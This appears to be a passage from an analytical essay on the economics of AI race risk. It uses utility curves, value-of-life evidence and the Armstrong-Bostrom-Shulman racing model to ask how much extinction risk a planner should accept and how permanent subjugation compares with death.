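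That result is too strong. It treats a new child as a full replacement for a parent who dies, and people who have lost a parent don't see it that way. Most people would give some weight both to keeping the living alive and to having descendants, which puts them between the first two rows.

The paradox in the title is that a higher M makes everyone more impatient, including people who care about their descendants. They become less willing to pay now for later benefits, which can include protection against extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the risk, because those people then expect a longer future. A slower and safer path to AI is supposed to be such a measure, so the paradox mostly explains why societies neglect the problem and doesn't justify accepting a higher risk.

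### A future without discounting

On Jones's curve with γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can't exceed 7. If winning an AI race brought unlimited consumption at once, the gain over 2 percent growth would be 1 unit in the first year, 0.98 in the second, and so on, adding up to about 50 without discounting. Extinction would lose 7 units a year for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted. The break-even risk is 0.7 percent if that is 1,000 years and 0.0007 percent if it is a million, and it approaches zero as the future gets longer.

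Longer lives for people already alive are also a bounded gain. Suppose 8 billion people would live at any time for the next million years, and a successful launch would give each person alive today another 1,360 years. The gain is 1,360 years per person and the loss from extinction is a million, so the break-even risk is 0.14 percent, compared with 97 percent when only people alive today count. Bostrom used to include future people in this way. Haggstrom quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred times a million lives.

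This argument fails if the gain also lasts as long as humanity does. The most important example is safety from other threats. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent and a successful launch would permanently halve it, humanity's expected future doubles from 1,000 years to 2,000. A planner who cares only about the length of that future would accept up to a 50 percent risk of immediate extinction from the launch.

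But that again compares launching now with never launching. If restraint provides the same protection 20 years later, humanity can expect about 1,980 years, and the break-even risk is 1 percent. Someone who cares about the long future can therefore support a large gamble only if she thinks a delay would permanently close off the safer path, or that the next few decades are unusually dangerous.

A permanently larger population is another lasting gain. Houlden builds on Jones's observation that extra people are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how many people exist. If AI makes the population grow at a yearly rate n while it is in use, Jones's rule becomes v(c) = g/(δ − n), where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is growth in consumption and δ is the yearly extinction risk. With g at 10 percent, δ at 1 percent and n at half a percent, a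 planner with γ = 2 uses the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5 and accepts a total extinction risk of 10 percent instead of 4. Under log utility, the total risk rises from 33 to 75 percent. If n is greater than δ, the planner never stops using the AI.

### A curve over the number of people

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, found the same problem in Jones's single gamble. With the original settings, including a halved death rate, the planner accepts a 30 percent risk. If AI instead raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the planner accepts 52 percent, and faster growth soon justifies near-certain extinction. The blogger's remedy is to make the planner risk-averse about population size as well as consumption. Using the logarithm of population lowers the accepted risk to 36 percent, and a more curved CRRA function lowers it to 8 percent.

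These figures depend on the utility the post assigns to extinction, which is zero in every version, as in Jones's model. In the log version, harsimony also sets today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, today's whole population initially counts the same as no people at all. Shifting a utility curve is harmless only if every outcome shifts with it, but here the utility of extinction stays at zero.

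Evaluating the curve itself at zero people gives a very different result. Replacing consumption with the number of people, N, in the CRRA formula gives a function w, with a risk-aversion coefficient for population, κ (kappa). When κ is 1 or more, w falls to minus infinity as N goes to zero, so the break-even risk of extinction is zero whatever the prize. The planner again faces an infinite loss, and must race if a rival's AI is even slightly more likely to kill everyone.

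This version of the infinite loss avoids the objection that it makes a single death infinitely bad. One death among 8 billion lowers w only slightly, so the planner can treat road safety or a new medicine much as Jones's planner would, and still refuse any gamble with everyone's lives.

On the log curve, going from 8 billion people to 8,000 lowers utility by 13.8 units, and going from 8,000 to one lowers it by another 9. The last person's death then lowers it by infinitely more than all the other deaths combined. That is implausible, and a single survivor couldn't continue the species anyway. The sensible repair is a floor, as with consumption, set at the smallest population that could recover. Anything below it would count as extinction.

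With a floor of 1,000 people, extinction lowers log utility by 15.9 units, and the certain death of a tenth of humanity lowers it by 0.105. A 10 percent chance of extinction is therefore about 15 times as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people, whereas Jones's planner rates them equal. Lowering the floor to 50 people raises the ratio only to 18. With κ = 2, the ratio is about 7 million for a floor of 1,000 and 144 million for a floor of 50. As with consumption, the choice of floor has little effect under log utility, but the result depends almost entirely on it when the utility function is more curved.

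Even the mild log version has consequences that are hard to accept. A death matters less when more people are alive, so it counts an eighth as much in a world of 8 billion as in a world of 1 billion. A planner using log utility would also let half of humanity die for certain if the only alternative were a 5 percent chance of extinction, because losing half of humanity lowers utility by 0.69 and the gamble lowers expected utility by 0.79. A planner who adds up deaths would make that sacrifice only to avoid an extinction risk above 50 percent.

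## Total subjugation as poverty, as the equal of death, or as worse

To value extinction, a planner only has to decide what the lost lives would have been worth, but total subjugation leaves people alive, so she also has to decide how good their lives are. She can treat the subjugated as poor people and read the utility of their consumption off the curve. She can count subjugation as equal to extinction, because both end humanity's chance of a better future. Or she can give subjugation a separate value below that of death.

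### Subjugated people as poor people

The CRRA curve gives a utility to anyone whose consumption you know. Suppose a subjugated person consumes a tenth of what the average American does today, or $4,000 a year. On Jones's curves, where death scores 0 and a year of the average American's life scores 6, her utility is 6 + ln 0.1, or +3.7, with log utility. With γ = 2 it is 7 − 10, or −3, and with γ = 3 it is 6.5 − 50, or −43.5. Other levels of consumption give:

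| Consumption under subjugation (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 1/2 | 5.3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 1/4 | 4.6 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 1/10 | 3.7 | −3 | −43.5 |

If subjugation cuts consumption to a tenth of today's level, it lowers utility by 2.3 units with log utility, by 9 with γ = 2 and by 49.5 with γ = 3. Death lowers utility by 6 units in all three cases, so subjugation is less bad than death with log utility, 1.5 times as bad with γ = 2 and more than eight times as bad with γ = 3. The regime is the same in each case, but the neutral consumption level, at which living is no better than death, is far below a tenth of today's consumption with log utility and above a tenth with the other two.

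This is a poor reason to think subjugation is worse than death. The γ = 2 curve also gives a free person on $4,000 a utility of −3, and very few free people on that income would rather be dead.

There is some reason to expect subjugated people to be poor. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that people outside the ruling party in twentieth-century totalitarian states often lived close to starvation, because the rulers put weapons and internal security first. A totalitarian world government could let its economy stagnate indefinitely, since it would have no rivals to keep up with. But a ruler with advanced AI might be able to give everyone twice today's consumption at almost no cost, and subjugation would then rank above the present on all three curves (top row of the table).

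### Can a consumption level stand for lost freedom?

You could try to repair this by asking what level of consumption would be as bad as losing your freedom. When γ is 1 or more, such a level always exists, because utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If you think a year of subjugation has a utility of −3, the equivalent consumption is $4,000 a year with γ = 2, $9,200 with γ = 3, or about $5 with log utility.

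Lost freedom probably doesn't behave like lost consumption. If subjugation is treated as equivalent to losing nine tenths of consumption, a ruler who gives people ten times as many goods makes up for it exactly. Another method is to subtract a fixed penalty from utility, however much people consume. With γ = 2, today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so no amount of goods can make up for a penalty larger than 1. With log utility, a 20-fold rise in consumption makes up for a penalty of 3. The two methods can give the same value for a subjugated person on today's income and very different values for a rich one, and evidence about how people spend their money can't settle which method is right.

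Bernoulli's rich prisoner put a price on freedom, since he wanted more ducats to buy his release. But his release was for sale, whereas nobody sells an exit from total subjugation. His offer was also limited by the money he could raise. A prisoner with ten ducats might hate prison just as much but could offer only ten.

Economists avoid that limit with death by looking at small risks, and the same approach would work here. If someone would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death and $500 to remove an equal risk of lifelong subjugation, then subjugation is half as bad as death for her. This calculation works for any γ and doesn't require a consumption level for subjugated people. But workers don't choose between jobs with different risks of total subjugation, so the figures would have to come from surveys.

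### Better red than dead

People in the West argued over a similar comparison for much of the Cold War, under the slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red". A country that kept nuclear weapons ran some risk of nuclear war, and giving them up raised its risk of Soviet domination. The better policy depended partly on how bad domination would be compared with death.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), allowed that someone might sincerely prefer dying in a nuclear attack to living under Russian rule, but he thought few people could share that preference. His example was Warsaw under martial law, where people were already suffering what the West would suffer if it gave in to Soviet blackmail. Kenny doubted that anyone could believe they wanted the West to end their suffering by bombing their city.

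This is better evidence than the guesses of people who have never lived under such a government, but it may not extend to the worst cases. Caplan distinguishes totalitarian states from authoritarian ones, many of which provide reasonable prosperity and happiness, and Poland in the early 1980s was probably closer to the authoritarian kind. The Poles could also hope that martial law would end.

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, objected that a personal preference is too narrow a basis for the decision, because a nuclear war would also kill people in countries that took no part in it and might prevent later generations from existing. He also appealed to liberty, arguing that people who would rather die than submit could still choose death under Soviet domination, whereas a nuclear war would kill those who would rather live.

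McMahan's argument implies that a subjugated life can't have a utility below zero in the judgement of the person living it, as long as she is free to end it. A ruler with total control might take that choice away. People also have reasons to stay alive that have little to do with how good their lives are, such as children who depend on them. So the argument supports a lower bound of zero on utility under ordinary domination, but supports it much less under total subjugation.

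McMahan also doubted that fighting would save anyone's freedom. He cited the historian Michael Howard, who expected any government that emerged in the United States after a nuclear war to be authoritarian. The same worry applies to an AI race, because a state that concentrates power to win might not leave its own citizens free. Caplan warns of a similar risk in measures against global catastrophes in general, since large movements that demand great sacrifices to avert a grave danger have often led to totalitarian rule.

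Preferring domination to death doesn't settle which policy is better, because that also depends on how much worse death is. If giving up nuclear weapons would cut the chance of nuclear war from 10 to 2 percent but raise the chance of domination from 2 to 30 percent, disarming is better only if domination is less than 8/28, or 29 percent, as bad as war. With log utility, a fall to a tenth of today's consumption is 38 percent as bad as death, so someone who equated domination with that fall and war with death should keep the weapons, even though she prefers domination to death.

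McMahan's argument for disarmament therefore relied on future generations. He held that their existence matters considerably more than their freedom from Soviet domination. If domination eventually ends and nuclear war leads to extinction, counting later generations makes domination a much smaller loss than war. If domination lasts forever, though, those generations are subjugated too.

### Subjugation counted as extinction

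Because of that possibility, many writers on existential risk put permanent subjugation in the same category as extinction. Growiec and Prettner quote the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". A world in which people survive but can never regain control of their future fits this definition, and Growiec and Prettner's "AI doom" covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. In one of their scenarios, people gradually lose agency and purpose as an AI runs the economy, which they note could end in disempowerment without extinction. In their formula, though, this scenario raises the yearly risk of extinction, after which utility is zero.

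That approximation gets better the richer people would otherwise have been, because the utility they keep under subjugation is a smaller share of what they would have had. Suppose everyone is held at a tenth of today's consumption forever, which gives a log utility of 3.7. Subjugation loses 38 percent as much as extinction if people would otherwise have stayed at today's consumption, 71 percent as much if they would have become a thousand times richer, and 81 percent as much if they would have become a million times richer.

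With γ = 2, no one's utility can exceed 7, which limits how much subjugation can take away. A person held at a quarter of today's consumption has a utility of 3, so the loss from subjugation at that level is at most 57 percent of the loss from extinction, even if the alternative was infinite wealth. The two losses come close only if the free future would also have held many more people than the subjugated one. If it would have held a hundred times as many, all with a utility of 7, the loss from subjugation is 99.6 percent of the loss from extinction.

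Treating the two as equal also requires the subjugation to be permanent. If a regime had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would last 100 years on average, which is a thousandth of a 100,000-year future.

Caplan examines how long a totalitarian state could last. He argues that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because Stalin's and Mao's successors were less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth, partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. He doesn't think the systems had become unaffordable, since both governments were most secure while millions were starving.

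Officials of a world government would have no freer country to envy. Caplan adds that future technology might solve the problem of succession, for example through brain scans that expose sceptics within the party or drugs that keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

Caplan guesses there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His guess falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 percent if it drops to one. A thousand years is only 0.1 percent of a million-year future, so someone who gives weight to the long-term future shouldn't treat his scenario as equal to extinction unless they expect it to last far longer than his thousand-year minimum.

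Caplan also considers a scenario close to an AI race that Bostrom suggested to him, in which a nation or bloc uses a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. If he is right, the fear of losing a race should carry little weight, because permanent subjugation by the winner is unlikely, however bad it would be.

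### Subjugation as worse than death

Caplan warns against taking totalitarianism lightly just because most people would survive it. Even in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, three quarters of the population were still alive after three years. He suggests that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", and supports this with a passage from George Orwell's *1984* in which a ruler promises a world of ever more pain.

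Caplan also says that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. The two statements are compatible. If subjugation is s times as bad as extinction, a chance p of subjugation is better than certain extinction as long as p × s is below 1. With p at 5 percent, s can be anything below 20. So he can place subjugation well below death, but not infinitely far below it.

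If total subjugation has a utility below zero, a planner who adds up utilities would want the whole subjugated population to die. The same awkward consequence followed for Jones's poorest people, and Kenny found it absurd for Warsaw. The utility assigned also depends on who does the scoring. Caplan mentions that drugs or genetic engineering might produce a docile population that wants to do what its government asks. These people might rate their own lives highly, and anyone who ranked their world below extinction would be overruling them.

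Health economists have more experience than anyone else with scoring states as worse than death. They need such scores to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost, because many people say they would rather die than live with certain illnesses. The EQ-5D, a questionnaire that health services use, describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. A "value set" then turns each combination of answers into a number, with 0 for dead and 1 for perfect health.

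These numbers usually come from the time trade-off. An interviewer asks how many years of perfect health you would find as good as ten years in some worse state. If you answer six, the state has a value of 0.6. Nobody can live for a negative number of years, so this method can't produce a negative value, and researchers handle states worse than death separately. According to the review *Time trade-off*, the most common approach is to ask first whether you would prefer immediate death to living in the state.

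If you would prefer death to the state, the interviewer offers ten years of life, the first part in the state and the rest in perfect health, and looks for the split that you consider as good as dying now. If that split includes x years of perfect health, the state's value is −x/(10 − x). Someone who needs five good years to make up for five bad ones gives the state a value of −1. Someone who needs nine and three quarter years to make up for three months gives it −39. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* follows earlier studies in rescaling these values so that they all stay above −1, which turns −1 into −0.5 and −39 into −0.975.

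Newer studies avoid the extreme scores by putting good years before the bad ones. A respondent might compare ten years of perfect health followed by ten years in the state with a shorter life in perfect health. If the respondent would give up all ten good years to escape the state, it gets the lowest possible value, −1. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* reports that early versions of this design confused respondents and produced inconsistent answers, and that the wording of the choice strongly affected the results. Researchers now use this design only for states that a respondent has already judged worse than death.

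Even so, the values depend heavily on the method. The British value set from the 1990s assigns −0.594 to the worst state, which has the most severe problems in all five areas, and puts more than a third of all states below death. Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, found −0.285 for the worst state in England and only 5.1 percent of states below death. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on treatments, declined to use that set because an independent review raised concerns about its data and modelling (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). Rowen and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, then interviewed 1,200 people and found −0.567 for the worst state.

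The two accepted British values for the worst state are almost the same, but OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that the scores between that state and full health differ substantially. These differences affect real decisions. NICE reports that switching to the new set raises the cost of each quality-adjusted year of life by a median of 59 percent for treatments that don't extend life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis, and lowers it by a median of 12 percent for cancer medicines.

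The cut-off at −1 can change the sign of an average. In *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, 23 of 61 people preferred death to the worst state. Very low scores from a minority pulled the state's average value down to −1.6, far below death. When the researchers replaced every score below −1 with −1, the average rose to 0.05, just above death.

Some researchers doubted that scores below zero, which mark states as worse than death, mean much, because their average hardly changes as the states get worse. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, showed that each person's scores below zero do fall as states get worse, but averaging across people hides this. As a state gets worse, more people cross their own threshold for rating it worse than death, and their new scores just below zero pull the average back up. These thresholds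 vary widely. Among the 983 Dutch respondents, 382 rated none of their ten states worse than death, and two rated all ten that way.

*Does context matter?* found that people in Australia, Ireland and the UK rated more states worse than death when they imagined receiving palliative care, especially with three months to live rather than two years. This seems to conflict with the idea that subjugation gets worse the longer it lasts, though being close to death is different from living a long life under someone else's control.

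Nobody in these studies valued subjugation, but the studies offer a useful check on the poverty calculation. Dividing Jones's utilities by 6 puts today's life at 1 and death at 0, roughly as in the health scale. A life on $4,000 a year then scores 0.62 with log utility, −0.5 with γ = 2 and −7.3 with γ = 3. The γ = 2 score is almost as low as the score for having extreme problems in all five areas of health, and the γ = 3 score is about 13 times as far below death as that health state.

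### How near a rival's victory comes to disaster

The score for subjugation can also affect how much risk competitors take to avoid it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. A team's own success is worth 1, an AI disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, which amounts to counting subjugation as extinction. If e is above 1, a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The paper mentions this last case but doesn't analyze it.

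Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

Now suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A team that wins can expect s, while a team that loses can expect s × (1 − e), so winning is worth s × e more. On the other hand, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε whenever this team wins, and each of n equal teams wins one time in n. The gain and the cost are equal when

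s × e / µ = 1/n, or s = µ / (e × n).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. More enmity never makes the race safer, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this also holds when teams know their own capabilities or everyone's.

Setting µ to 1 shows what the different scores for subjugation do to the risk. Suppose that winning multiplies a team's consumption by ten, that a disaster kills everyone, and that a rival's victory leaves the losers with a tenth of today's consumption. Jones's curves then give an enmity for each γ. The last two rows go beyond the range that the paper covers, but the same algebra applies:

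| How teams score a rival's victory | Enmity | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty, log utility | 0.55 | 10% | 64% |
| Same as extinction | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Poverty, γ = 2 | 1.43 | 65% | 86% |
| Poverty, γ = 3 | 7.7 | 94% | 97% |

The teams will cut safety if they believe, even wrongly, that a rival would treat them intolerably, and this raises the risk of a disaster for everyone. Placing subjugation below death without good evidence is therefore dangerous, especially if the score comes from the bottom of a curve fitted to average Americans.

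Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. In the two-team example, an enmity of 0.5 or less removes the risk. If only consumption mattered, and each team could rely on the other to leave it half of today's consumption, enmity would be between 0.28 and 0.36 on all three curves, so neither team would cut safety.

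## What evidence can fix the curve and its zero point

Like most of the risk limits discussed so far, these enmity scores depend on an assumed γ and on where the curve crosses zero. Economists have estimated γ more than a thousand times, and a few researchers have tried to locate the point at which life is no better than death. The estimates of γ vary widely, partly because economists use one number to describe several kinds of choice.

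### Estimates of γ

The standard way to estimate γ compares the growth of people's consumption with the returns on their savings and shares. Shares tend to lose value in bad times, so someone who demands a large extra return before holding them has a high γ. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies. They average 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance, but much of that comes from publication bias. Researchers and journals tend to drop results that are statistically weak or have the wrong sign, so the published estimates tend to be too high. The paper's corrected mean is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

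Modellers often assume much more risk aversion than empirical studies estimate. The working-paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), also gathers 446 values of γ that researchers used in their models. The most common assumed value is 10, whereas the most common estimate is 1. Many of the modellers simply cite a 1985 paper that called 10 a reasonable upper bound.

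Lottery experiments give lower values of γ. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 participants in 69 countries, and found a mean γ of 0.33 for gains. This isn't quite the same quantity as γ for total consumption, because the experiments measure gains from wherever the participant starts. The estimates also allow for people giving too much or too little weight to probabilities, which accounts for some of the caution that expected utility theory would attribute to γ. The best predictor of a study's result was how the experimenters had posed the choices, which makes it doubtful that people have one stable γ.

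Other methods fall in between. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, used income tax schedules, saving, consumer demand and insurance purchases to estimate an elasticity of 1.5. Their confidence interval excludes 1, the value in official British guidance. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* reports hypothetical choices about risk, time, inequality and giving to others. The median γ runs from 0.6 to 13.2 depending on the kind of choice, and people with a high γ for risk are only modestly more likely to have a high γ for inequality.

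The break-even risk in a race depends heavily on where γ falls in this range. Suppose a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, and the race either multiplies consumption by ten or kills everyone. The break-even risk of extinction is then 48 percent at γ = 0.33, 28 percent at γ = 1 (log utility), 19 percent at γ = 1.5 and 2.7 percent at γ = 7.

### How fast the value of life should rise with income

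Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, worked out a way to check whether the γ from money gambles also fits gambles with survival. For small risks, the VSL is the utility of being alive divided by the marginal utility of money. If your income rises by 1 percent, each dollar matters γ percent less to you, so you will pay about γ percent more for the same cut in your risk of dying. Your life has also become slightly better, which raises the price a little further. Together these give the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent:

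elasticity ≈ γ + 1/v,

where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The approximation ignores the part of the extra income that you spend on safety, which Kaplow thinks is small.

With v at 6, the income elasticity of VSL should be 1.17 with log utility, 2.17 at γ = 2 and 3.17 at γ = 3. But *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002), a review of studies of how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, found an elasticity of only 0.5 to 0.6, with every confidence interval below 1. If people are cautious enough with money to have a γ of 2 or more, their VSL should rise much faster with income than these studies found.

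Kaplow considered several explanations for why wage studies find a lower income elasticity of VSL than the finance estimates of γ imply. Leaving money to your children reduces the loss from death, but if that benefit is a fixed fraction of the utility of living, the elasticity doesn't change. Life insurance also reduces the loss, but workers typically held a few hundred thousand dollars of it, against a VSL of $4 million to $9 million. Workers might underestimate the dangers of their jobs, but better-paid workers probably do so less, which would raise the measured elasticity. γ might also rise with income, since the investors in the finance studies are richer than the workers in the wage studies. He found no strong evidence that it does, and one study found the reverse.

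A later exception is more promising. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) cites work by other economists showing that the elasticity can be lower than γ if people can adjust their working hours, or if working more makes them value consumption more.

Kaplow also thought that lowering γ wouldn't help, because on his curve the elasticity stays at 1 or more even when γ is below 1. That result holds only if being alive has almost no value apart from consumption. If we add a constant for being alive and fit it to v = 6, as Jones does, the elasticity is 0.5 when γ is 0.33. The results of the lottery experiments and the wage studies are then consistent. But the constant is so large that someone who consumes nothing still has three quarters of the average American's utility.

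### Newer elasticities, and the γ they imply

More recent studies have also narrowed the gap. The largest dataset, in *Potential VSL adjustment factors* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. The main model gives an income elasticity of 1.1. Across all the models and earlier reviews, most estimates are at or slightly above 1, within a range of 0.5 to 1.5. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* therefore advises governments to use 1, and to test 0.5 when adjusting between rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones.

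The few studies that follow one population over time have found higher elasticities. One put the elasticity for American workers between 1940 and 1980 at 1.5 to 2, and another found 3 for the Chinese city of Chengdu between 2005 and 2016. In Taiwan, Hammitt and colleagues found that the VSL rose fivefold between 1982 and 1997 while household earnings rose by 60 percent, which suggests an elasticity of 2 to 5. They didn't trust that result. A worker's VSL depends on which job she has chosen, so they estimated it for each worker and compared workers with different household incomes, which gave an elasticity of 0.65 to 0.91.

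Kaplow's formula also works backwards, because γ is the elasticity minus 1/v. With v at 6 and today's consumption at $40,000, each elasticity fixes the whole CRRA curve:

| Income elasticity of the VSL today | Implied γ | Break-even risk, tenfold consumption or extinction | Break-even risk, unlimited consumption or extinction | Neutral consumption level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 48% | 100% | none |
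| 1 | 0.83 | 32% | 100% | $0 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 21% | 33% | $1,500 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 15% | 17% | $4,700 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 8.2% | 8.3% | $10,300 |

In the row for an elasticity of 1, a year of life is worth six years of consumption at every income. In Jones's simplest model, a planner facing a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction stops using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With an elasticity of 1 the value never reaches ten, so the planner keeps using AI until it kills everyone. Governments that follow the OECD's advice on valuing road safety use numbers that, taken literally, would justify that choice.

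The elasticity can't be 0.5 at every income. If it were, the value of a year of life would shrink relative to consumption as people got richer. By Kaplow's formula, γ would fall to zero at nine times today's consumption, and people who consumed more than that would seek out fair bets.

The evidence on survival therefore points to a γ of about 1 or a little below, which is also what Elminejad and colleagues find in economics after correcting for publication bias. A γ this low makes large gambles with extinction look acceptable, so better data may not justify caution. But the data are weakest at the high incomes where a race would start. Within high-income countries, the OECD's estimates run from −0.6 to 1.5, and most are statistically insignificant. Nobody has observed the VSL of people ten times richer than today's Americans. Hall and Jones's evidence on health spending, however, points towards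 a higher γ of 2.

Like the VSL itself, even a well-measured elasticity covers only small risks that each person takes alone.

### How low consumption must fall to be as bad as death

In the table, the neutral consumption level is calculated from γ, so evidence about that level is also evidence about γ. A life on $800 a year seems no worse than death. If so, a CRRA curve that matches Jones's VSL must have a γ of at most about 1.2. Even with γ at 1.2, unlimited consumption would justify an extinction risk of up to 45 percent.

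Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, needed a neutral level to compare countries by how long people live as well as by income. Earlier work had found no fall in inequality between countries up to the 1990s, but they find one once they count gains in longevity. Counting those gains requires a money value for an extra year of life at a poor country's income, and that value depends on how far the income is above the neutral level. With the neutral level of $5,700 from Jones's γ = 2 curve, longer lives in the poorest countries would count as a loss.

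That is a good reason to want a low neutral level, but their level was calibrated rather than measured. A neutral level calibrated from a curve and a VSL is whatever those two imply, and nobody has checked it by asking people who live near it.

Poor people's behavior is better evidence. People in low- and middle-income countries also pay for safety, which nobody whose life was worse than death would do. The support is thinner for the very poorest, since the OECD had to pool all low- and middle-income countries to have enough studies. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) calculate a VSL for each of 189 countries, from $45,000 to $18.3 million, but they base these on national income, so the lowest figure doesn't show what people in that country would pay.

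People living on very little also rarely choose to die. But some may stay alive for the sake of their children, as subjugated people might. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is a neutral life like?* points out that suicide figures can miss much of the worst suffering, because pain at the end of life may be unexpected and euthanasia is hard to get. It adds that surveys seldom reach people who are dying or incapacitated. These cases suggest that some lives are worse than death, but mostly because of illness, so they are weak evidence that low consumption alone makes a life that bad.

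Researchers can use surveys to ask people about the zero point directly. The Happier Lives Institute, a charity research group that studies wellbeing, calls it the neutral point. Its report *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* defines this as the point on a wellbeing scale equivalent to non-existence, and notes that evidence about it is scarce. Its *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) lists several estimates on a 0–10 life satisfaction scale. In one study, 79 people in the UK put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26 on average. In another, 128 people put the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance at 5.30 on average. A third study, of 75 people, used time trade-offs like those in health economics and got 2.00.

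The choice among these figures determines whether the average life counts as better or worse than being dead. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Global life satisfaction distribution*, estimates that the world average in 2020 was 5.14. Interpolating from its figures puts about 9 percent of people below 1.26, 15 percent below 2 and 51 percent below 5.30. If the neutral point is 5.30, the average person is slightly worse off than dead, and a planner who adds up satisfaction would count extinction as a small gain. But people who rate their lives at 4 are dissatisfied and usually don't want to die, which is good evidence against reading 5.30 as the value of being dead. The two lower figures fit the question better, though they come from about 150 people in one rich country.

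None of these surveys gives a consumption level, because converting satisfaction into income requires another curve. They don't cover extinction either, because respondents were judging one person's life in a world that continues and weren't asked how much they value other people's survival.

### Curves that stay finite at zero

Millner suggests replacing the CRRA curve with a wider family, harmonic absolute risk aversion, that includes CRRA as a special case. Some functions in this family behave like CRRA at high consumption, but their utility approaches a finite value as consumption nears zero. He shows that these functions keep welfare finite even when catastrophic risks have fat tails, and that the tails then have little effect on policy over a plausible range of parameter values.

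The economist Masako Ikefuji and co-authors proposed a curve of this type, which they call Pareto utility:

u(c) = 1 − (λ / (c + λ))^k.

Utility is 0 at zero consumption and can never go above 1. Relative risk aversion is (k + 1) × c / (c + λ), so it is close to zero for the destitute and approaches k + 1 for the rich.

Take k = 1, which makes u(c) = c / (c + λ), and treat death as equal to zero consumption. A year of life is then worth 1 + c/λ years of consumption. To make that 6 for the average American, λ has to be a fifth of today's consumption, or $8,000. The next table compares this curve with two of Jones's, all scaled so that death is 0 and today is 1:

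| Consumption a year | Log utility | CRRA, γ = 2 | Pareto utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | minus infinity | minus infinity | 0 |
| $800 | 0.35 | −7.2 | 0.11 |
| $4,000 | 0.62 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| $40,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $400,000 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Above today's consumption, the Pareto curve is close to CRRA with γ = 2, and unlimited wealth justifies at most a 17 percent risk of extinction. Below that level, everyone with any consumption scores above death. The value of a year of life never falls below one year of consumption, so Rosen's anomaly, in which poor people would pay for a lower chance of survival, disappears. The Pareto curve fits the VSL, gives the poor a sensible score and implies refusing a one-in-three chance of extinction for unlimited wealth, a combination that none of the CRRA curves achieves.

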